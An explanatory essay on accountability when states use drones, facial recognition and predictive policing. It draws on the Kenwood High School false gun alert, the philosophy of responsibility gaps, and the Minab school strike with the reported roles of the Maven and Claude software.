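# Accountability when states use drones, facial recognition and predictive policing

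## Accountability, and how drones, face recognition and crime prediction work

Police forces, border agencies and armed forces increasingly use software to help decide whom to watch, stop, arrest or attack. Drones take pictures from the air and, in war, carry weapons. Facial recognition links an image of a face to possible names. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. When such a system contributes to a wrongful arrest or a civilian death, many people have usually played a part, including the company that built the software, the officials who bought it, the staff who checked its output, and the officer or soldier who acted. The problem of accountability is to establish which of them must explain what happened, to whom, and with what consequences.

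A school security case from Maryland involved most of these parties. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was waiting for a ride home after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert software, which scans the school's camera footage for firearms, raised an alert at 7:04 p.m. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), two school safety officials and a police department official had looked at the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, by Tsui and Sottile for CNN, reports that police made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and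 searched him, and that he told a television station they had pointed a gun at him.

Everyone involved had some defence. Omnilert told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", since the software is meant to pass possible threats to people for checking. The district's reviewers had reached the right answer almost at once. The principal had bypassed them, but The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that the state's Inspector General for Education found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert. The officers were answering a call about a suspicious person with a weapon. The district retrained its staff. Thirteen months after the incident, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under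 Law's *Omnilert Litigation* gives the students' side, but no court has yet ruled on their claims.

### What accountability means

The most useful definition of accountability for such cases comes from work on the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wrote that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

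The actor can be a person or an organisation. With these systems it is often the deploying institution, meaning the police force, agency or military that uses a system, rather than the company that built it. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The forum does not have to be the actor's superior. A court, for example, can try a police chief whom it neither appointed nor instructs. But the actor must owe the account to a particular person or body and must not be free to stay silent. The account also comes after the fact, so Bovens classes public consultation before a decision as participation rather than accountability.

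Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility, even if none follow, separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. Consequences, as he uses the word, include fines, prison, a veto, a forced resignation and a ruined reputation. The body that imposes them may differ from the one that examined the conduct, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister.

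By this standard, there was some accountability in the Kenwood case. The inspector general investigated the district, judged its procedures and required a written response. The consequences were mild, though. Forums often depend on records that only the actor keeps, and this limited the questioning. Investigators were told that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because the district produced no attendance logs.

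Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency and legal liability. The school district was transparent when it published a minute-by-minute timeline within eight days. This gave any future forum information to use, but did not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability for this reason. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay damages or undergo punishment under a particular rule. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, and it can arise without personal fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. An actor can also be accountable without being liable, as when a minister resigns over a failure that broke no law.

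Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on what that person knew and could control. A person can be morally responsible even when there is no forum to which they must answer, and an agency may owe a full account of a death for which no single employee deserves much blame. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force in war; the ICRC (2026) has also called for binding new rules on autonomous weapons. Holding humans responsible still leaves open which of the dozens of people who may have been involved in a decision has to answer for it.

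### From sensor to strike

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Operators usually fly it from a ground station while watching its camera feed. The person who releases the weapon acts near the end of a long process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the damage. The phases overlap, and the decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

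Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the American version in more detail, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources into a database of thousands of possible targets, with a separate "no strike" list of buildings such as schools.
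3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

People make choices at each of these steps, and software now helps with many of them. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the version that a US Army corps developed through exercises. This version collects data from many sensors, and image recognition algorithms highlight objects that may be targets. Analysts review the highlighted images, and decision-makers choose among the targets. The software then sends each request up the chain of command for approval, passes it to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment. Chatbots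 came later. According to Defense One, Anthropic's Claude is an interface that helps people use Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets.

The gains are large. Probasco calls the older manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", and reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Some commentators also expect such software to improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

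Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be accurate, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees in the first place. An officer who approves the fifth target on a list may have had no say in how the list was made.

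### From photograph to candidate list

Police drones are mostly flying cameras. A face search can use a still from a drone, a frame from a shop's security video or a picture from social media. An investigator picks the image and sometimes crops or brightens it. The software finds the face and converts it into a long list of numbers, often called a template. Its makers have trained it to produce more similar templates for photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. The software then compares the new template with every template in a database, such as one built from arrest photographs, and computes a similarity score for each pair.

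A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. To use it, someone must set a threshold, a score below which the software discards a comparison. The remaining faces, ranked by score, form the candidate list. An analyst decides whether any face on the list is worth passing to an investigator, who decides what to do with the lead. Some agencies configure the search to return a fixed number of top-scoring faces, however low their scores, so it produces a list even if the person in the photograph is not in the database.

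The number of wrong matches in a face recognition search depends on the size of the database as well as the quality of the software. Suppose that photographs of two different people score above the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of one million photographs will return about ten wrong faces on average, whether or not the database includes the person the police are looking for. A higher threshold would remove most of the ten but would also miss more of the people the police want to find. Every threshold involves this trade-off, so choosing one is a policy decision even when a technician makes it.

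All this describes retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare an image from an earlier event with stored photographs. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The important human decisions in live recognition come before the scan, when someone compiles the watchlist and sets the threshold, and after a match, when an officer has a few seconds to decide whether to stop the person.

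How often such systems appear to go wrong depends heavily on the stage at which errors are counted. Omnilert's gun detector also uses scores, a threshold and human reviewers. The Kenwood students allege that more than 99 per cent of alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports narrower findings by the inspector general: monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the schools called for a police response. Some of the others showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. The same records can therefore support the claim that the detector is nearly always wrong, or the claim that monitoring filters out most of its errors before anyone calls the police.

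### From crime records to a forecast

Place-based predictive policing starts with records of the type, location and time of past incidents. The software divides a city into small cells and estimates how likely a crime is in each during the next shift. One well-known design, adapted from the study of earthquakes, gives every cell a background rate of crime. Each recent offence in or near a cell adds a temporary increase that fades over the following days, much as a large tremor raises the chance of aftershocks. The software marks the cells with the highest estimates on a map, and patrol officers spend part of their shift there. People choose which offences to include, how large the cells are and how many to mark. Officers decide what to do when they arrive, such as parking visibly at a corner or stopping whoever walks by.

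Person-based systems score individuals. Typical inputs are a person's previous arrests, whether they have been a victim of violence, and their links to other people in police files. Someone in the police force decides what score is high enough to act on and how to respond, such as with a visit from a social worker or closer surveillance.

Border agencies use related methods on vehicles. Jake Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans records from automated number-plate readers, labels vehicles suspicious based on their driving patterns and flags them for a stop. Associated Press journalists revealed the programme in 2025. Laperruque also describes how, in September 2025, an officer pulled over a woman on a road trip across several states and told her that her driving pattern had triggered a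 flag. An officer still decides whether to make the stop, but the reason for it comes from the software, and Laperruque worries that such "synthetic suspicion" will replace evidence.

Forecasts are harder for any forum to test than face matches, because a forecast is a claim about likelihood, while a match is a claim about a fact that a fingerprint or an alibi can refute. If nothing happens in a marked cell tonight, the forecast may have been wrong, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or a moderately likely event may not have occurred. A person with a high score likewise has no equivalent of an alibi with which to refute it.

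### Decision support, autonomy and the loop

All the software described so far is decision support, meaning that it recommends or ranks while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and note that one product may do several of these. By contrast, an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It doesn't need to contain artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

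Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the classification and acts on it. People do make decisions that shape an autonomous attack, but they make them early and in general terms, setting the types of target, the area and the duration. The weapon then applies those decisions to particular people and objects that its operator may never see.

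In practice, changing a setting can shift the boundary. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. An operator engages the selected target in manual mode, while the system does so independently in "auto-fire" mode. Military writers classify such arrangements by the human's role. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, as with Patriot in manual mode. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the system is running, as with a buried landmine.

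These terms specify a person's place in the process but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. At Kenwood, people were in the loop at several points. Three of them corrected the machine within two minutes, which is a fair argument for human review, but a fourth then undid the correction. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a user who relies too heavily on decision support can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. This is why people in debates on weapons often demand meaningful human control, which means that the outcome follows human reasons and an investigator can trace it to a person who understood the system.

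The danger comes from institutions that use working machines in ways that leave no one to answer for the results. These problems can arise without misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend, and which calls for different remedies. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, by the law professor Jeffrey Vagle (2026), is concerned with police reliance on systems that lack any agency, which is the situation here. Omnilert's software looked for objects shaped like guns and reported one. A targeting system that always followed orders would carry out unlawful orders as well as lawful ones.

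Accountability for a state's use of these tools can fail at four points. First, there may be no clearly responsible actor, because so many people were involved that each can blame another. Second, the official who formally made the decision may not have exercised real judgement, having had too little time, information or freedom to change the result, and so has little conduct to justify. Third, the forum that should hold the official to account, such as a court or legislature, may never learn that software played a part or may be unable to obtain the records. Fourth, there may be no consequences, even when an inspector has established exactly what went wrong.

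## Can it happen that no one is responsible?

When a machine contributes to a wrongful death, an inquiry may fail to find the culprit because records are missing or witnesses disagree. Some philosophers argue that with certain machines, even a perfect inquiry would find no one who deserved the blame. They call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should answer, although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. It differs from the problem of many hands, which arises when many people each contribute a little to an outcome, with or without a machine.

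### The argument from control

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. A manufacturer tells the buyer what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described takes over control and responsibility. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, that is their own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible. Matthias holds that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

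A machine that goes on learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that adapt to traffic by trial and error. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and cannot design out such mistakes, because the system learns by making them. Inspecting the software would not have helped much either, since a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights rather than as rules that a programmer can read. Matthias also doubts that human supervisors can always solve the problem, because they cannot correct a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them to follow.

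Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Combined with Matthias's principle about control, Sparrow's reasoning runs as follows:

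1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The programmers did not control or foresee the attack. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices that they neither intended nor predicted. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
3. The commander sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target, and the orders did not determine what the aircraft did.
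4. The aircraft chose the target, but it cannot be responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and punishment requires someone who can suffer.
5. Therefore no one is responsible.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. Sparrow sees the same difficulty with child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

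Sparrow's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order to fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. His surrender case also involves a machine with purposes of its own. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, discusses a more realistic version, where the drone is ordered to attack only legitimate targets but misidentifies the surrendering soldiers as legitimate. If this version creates a responsibility gap, the gap does not depend on the drone pursuing aims other than those it was given.

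### What the commander controls

Himmelreich rejects the third premise. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed something else or nothing. But without the order, no one in the region would have been at risk from the drone. The commander therefore controls the risk, and Himmelreich argues that this is enough for responsibility.

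Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two prisoners and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer did not control which prisoner died, but no one would accept that as an excuse. Because a commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk, and loses both the climber and a ranger. The leader may deserve no blame but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise.

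This seems right, but it shows only that the commander must answer for the decision, not that the commander is guilty. Himmelreich leaves open when the commander is also blameworthy, and how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took. On foresight, he replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes, and that armies test weapons before using them. This is persuasive for errors of a known kind and frequency, but less so if a weapon that performed well on a desert test range behaves quite differently in a city and no one told the commander that it might.

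### Careful people and ordinary accidents

The premise about programmers has a similar weakness. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but this does not excuse her, because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only if no one was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case.

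If everyone took proper care, the harm starts to look like an ordinary accident. Matthias himself mentions a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist, because a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is machines that pose morally unacceptable risks.

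Others question the premise that a machine cannot be blamed. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that an AI system can deserve blame in some sense, and notes that writers in the debate use the word differently. Sparrow means punishment, while others mean a duty to explain one's conduct. Even if a machine can deserve some kind of blame, that would be of little use to a court, which cannot fine or imprison a target detector. Blaming the machine would also give the institution that deployed it an excuse.

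Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the idea that new technology can remove responsibility, which he sees as a flexible process that can adapt. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) describes part of this process, in which people who suffer harm demand reasons and their demands help to identify who is responsible. This fits well with Bovens's idea of accountability as a relationship with a forum. But demanding reasons works only if someone has to reply. A family whose house a foreign army has bombed may have no one to ask, unlike a patient who can question a hospital that used faulty software.

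### Would a gap matter?

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not very worrying. He disputes the fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour and Sparrow's claim that they make a war unjust. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. Königs defines a gap as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy, whether or not anyone ought to be responsible. He says that if the definition required that someone ought to be responsible, he would deny that gaps exist.

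Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), welcomes some responsibility gaps. He argues that handing tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious wrong, to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. In the use of force, however, that burden may be useful, because an officer who finds it painful to choose who will die has a reason to choose carefully. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be that commanders will use it as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgement.

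Danaher's earlier idea of a retribution gap is a separate and partly psychological claim. He defined it in 2016 as a mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the absence of anyone who deserves it. This gap could remain even if Himmelreich is right, because an officer who explains a decision and apologises may still not deserve punishment. According to Königs, Danaher also holds that mere negligence does not justify retributive blame, so finding a careless engineer would not close the gap either. One danger is that an angry public will blame whoever was most closely involved, even if that person does not deserve it.

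Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the debate has run four problems together:

- **Culpability:** no one deserves blame for the harm. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described.
- **Moral accountability:** the people who used the system cannot explain to others why they acted as they did.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency.
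- **Active responsibility:** the people who design and use the system do not recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm in the first place.

These gaps have different causes, some technical and some organisational, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Software that explains its output might help a detective to explain an arrest, but it would not help a suspect if the police kept its use secret. Most of the philosophical replies concern culpability, so even if they all succeed, a public agency can still leave people without an explanation.

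### What the law requires

Criminal law can also leave no one responsible, because most war crimes require intent. This generally means that the accused wanted the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon to kill civilians has that intent, and the weapon is just the means. But if the officer expected the weapon to hit only enemy soldiers and it kills civilians, the officer lacked that intent and the weapon cannot form it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this a mens rea gap, after the legal term for a guilty mind. They add that an officer may authorise an attack long before it happens, and can then deny knowing what the system would do.

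Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, also makes military commanders criminally responsible for some crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule may not cover harm done by autonomous weapons, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If a weapon cannot commit a crime, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

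It can also be hard to show that a commander knew enough to be held responsible. In the Blaškić case, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and held that a superior must have had information that gave notice of the offences. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute sets a broader standard, "should have known", so Malik and colleagues regard the question as open for that court. But a weapon that acts at machine speed may do harm before a commander has any warning.

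A state can be responsible even when no guilty individual is found. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state. These organs include the army, so a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that a machine picked the target. However, the state is responsible only if it has broken an international obligation, and it usually owes reparation to another state rather than directly to the victims. Malik and colleagues stress that a state can settle its responsibility towards other states without telling its own legislature or public who authorised the attack.

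The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed another remedy, "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays damages. States would have to pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even without proof that any individual was at fault. Victims could be compensated even if no one could be convicted, and governments would have a financial reason to choose more reliable weapons. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of doing business, and money would not close Danaher's retribution gap.

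### The same mistake with two systems

Suppose Major Hale has to stop enemy rocket launchers from using a country road. Hale sends out an autonomous weapon set to patrol the road for a day and attack any launcher it detects. The manufacturer has tested the weapon carefully and warned that it mistakes about one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. That afternoon the weapon destroys a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver.

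By Sparrow's reasoning, perhaps no one is to blame, because the manufacturer took care and disclosed the risk, Hale did not choose the lorry, and no one can punish the weapon. But the size of the risk supports Himmelreich's reply. If 140 civilian lorries use the road that day and the weapon's errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁰, or about 50 per cent. Hale could not have known which driver would die, but accepted an even chance that the weapon would mistakenly hit at least one lorry.

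Hale therefore has to answer for taking that risk. Taking it might have been justified if the launchers were about to destroy a town. If Hale never asked how many lorries used the road, taking it was negligent, and by Königs's argument there is no responsibility gap. A criminal court might still acquit Hale, who neither wanted to kill a civilian nor knew that it would happen. Whether or not Hale is convicted, the state could be responsible if the attack broke the laws of war.

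Suppose the army uses the same detector for decision support. A drone films the lorry, and the software labels it a launcher and recommends a strike. Lieutenant Brandt has to approve the strike before anyone can fire, but has 20 seconds, a blurred image and no way to find out what the label is based on. Every earlier recommendation that Brandt checked was correct. Brandt approves this one as well, and the driver dies.

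In theory, there is no longer a responsibility gap. Brandt controlled this strike even by Himmelreich's demanding definition, since the lorry would not have been destroyed without the approval. Sparrow also accepts that human approval of every attack would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. But he notes that part of the problem would remain. He asks whether a fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe is still responsible if the label is wrong.

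Little has changed for the driver's family. The same software has made the same mistake, and if they asked why he died, Brandt could say only that the screen showed a launcher. *Owning Decisions* (2024), which is about AI decision support, separates accountability, which depends on knowledge and control, from attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses something about the person who performs it. Brandt gave the approval, but the software classified the lorry as a launcher. A court might find no criminal intent either, because Brandt honestly believed that the target was military.

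Brandt's approval also protects other people from blame. Hale can say that a trained officer made the decision, and the manufacturer can say that its product only gave advice. Yet whoever decided that 20 seconds and a label were enough had more influence over the driver's fate than Brandt did. On Himmelreich's account, a commander must answer for taking that kind of risk, but the strike record may contain only Brandt's name.

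The philosophers' gap could arise mainly with truly autonomous weapons, which are still the subject of treaty talks. Face searches and crime forecasts support decisions, so when police use them there is nearly always an officer in Brandt's position, whose name is on the form. But whether that officer could have decided differently depends on how the institution has organised the work.

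## Blame spread over many people: the Minab school strike

An officer who approves a strike depends on work others have done, sometimes years earlier. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the site as a military facility, although it had been a school for years. Many people had a chance to correct the mistake. Three ideas from philosophy and the study of technology help explain how blame can be misplaced when so many people are involved.

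### Many hands, crumple zones and laundered agency

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected two simple solutions. Holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything can mean blaming a minister for things no minister could have known. Holding the whole organisation responsible treats the clerk who typed an order like the general who gave it. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they have a good excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance, though ignorance is a poor excuse for officials who should have found out.

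The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures by several people. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

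Even a complete inquiry could not close a responsibility gap. In a problem of many hands, such an inquiry would usually find several people who were partly at fault, but finding them and dividing the blame is hard. The two problems can look alike if every contribution was small and excusable.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human takes far more of the blame than they deserve, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of its cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the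 discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' errors rather than the automation that had left them out of practice.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced a third idea, agency laundering, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). It hides who made a decision, much as money laundering hides where money came from. Someone responsible for a decision hands part of it to a technology or procedure and presents that process as neutral or expert, which discourages others from demanding an explanation. For example, a police chief who wants more patrols in one district might buy software that will recommend them, then tell residents that the computer chose their street. There is no responsibility gap in this case, because the chief is responsible, and unlike the pilot in a crumple zone, the chief benefits from the confusion.

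### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school on the first day of the war. The mission's report is public, as are the satellite pictures and videos, but the Pentagon has not published the findings of its own inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about the American databases, warnings and software comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

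Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, the tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Defense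 Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not directly address the flaws when journalists asked about them.

People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Repeated reviews protect less than they seem to if the reviewers share a source. If five people check a record independently and each misses one error in ten, all five will miss only one error in 100,000. But if they all rely on the same outdated entry, the fifth check adds almost nothing to the first.

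The age of the pictures may not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the fence went up. A reviewer may have seen the fence without realising what it meant, or may have had no reason to question a label older than the picture.

Reviewers should have checked the site again shortly before the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for Semafor, describes the usual procedure for targets that the military selects in advance. Lawyers scrutinise the list, and in the last 24 to 48 hours reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The military can also check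 the intelligence behind a target through an optional process called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used it.

In July, two of CNN's sources made a more serious allegation. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), they said senior commanders had ignored warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. If this is true, at least some of those in charge knew the lists had a problem, even if they did not know that one of the targets was a school.

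Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. The Pentagon had begun placing such specialists in its military commands under a 2022 plan, partly to help planners understand where civilians were. Amnesty International USA says that President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have since "slashed" the Pentagon's programmes for preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment at Minab to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The specialists might have missed the school too, but it was not hard to find, as Reuters located it in Iranian business listings.

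### Maven and the human approval

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said that military records still labelled the Minab school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They thought some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

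The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Defense One says Claude does not itself recommend targets. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

As far as outsiders can tell, a person approved the strike, consistent with Admiral Cooper's statement that humans always make the final decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made this decision, but that was his own assessment. Public accounts do not reveal who the officer was, what was on the screen, how long the officer had to look at it, or whether the officer could access the record behind the label.

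### How many people died

Reported death tolls ranged from at least 165 to at least 175. On 11 March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. That month the chair of the UN mission spoke of more than 168, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice. Klare wrote in May that the strike had killed over 170 people. In a July letter, a group of US senators still gave at least 175, including about 120 children. A separate UN communication that month cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not treat this as a final count.

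Airwars (2026), a research group that records civilian deaths, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and family, and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. The UN mission's report also gives 157 dead, including 123 children. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, use the same minimum and count at least 26 school staff among the dead. A count based on names is the safest minimum, though it can miss people whom no source names. The claim in Consortium News that more than 150 schoolchildren died does not fit the Airwars count.

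### People, software or a war crime

Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They meant the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for a long time. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since it can take in far more information and could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet. Officials cited by The New York Times (2026) also thought the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime.

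The later report about the analyst's note weakens part of this argument. The analyst did notice the changes, seven years before the strike, but the information was stored in a system that commanders did not use. Software that could recognise a school would have been no more useful than the analyst if its results had gone into the same system.

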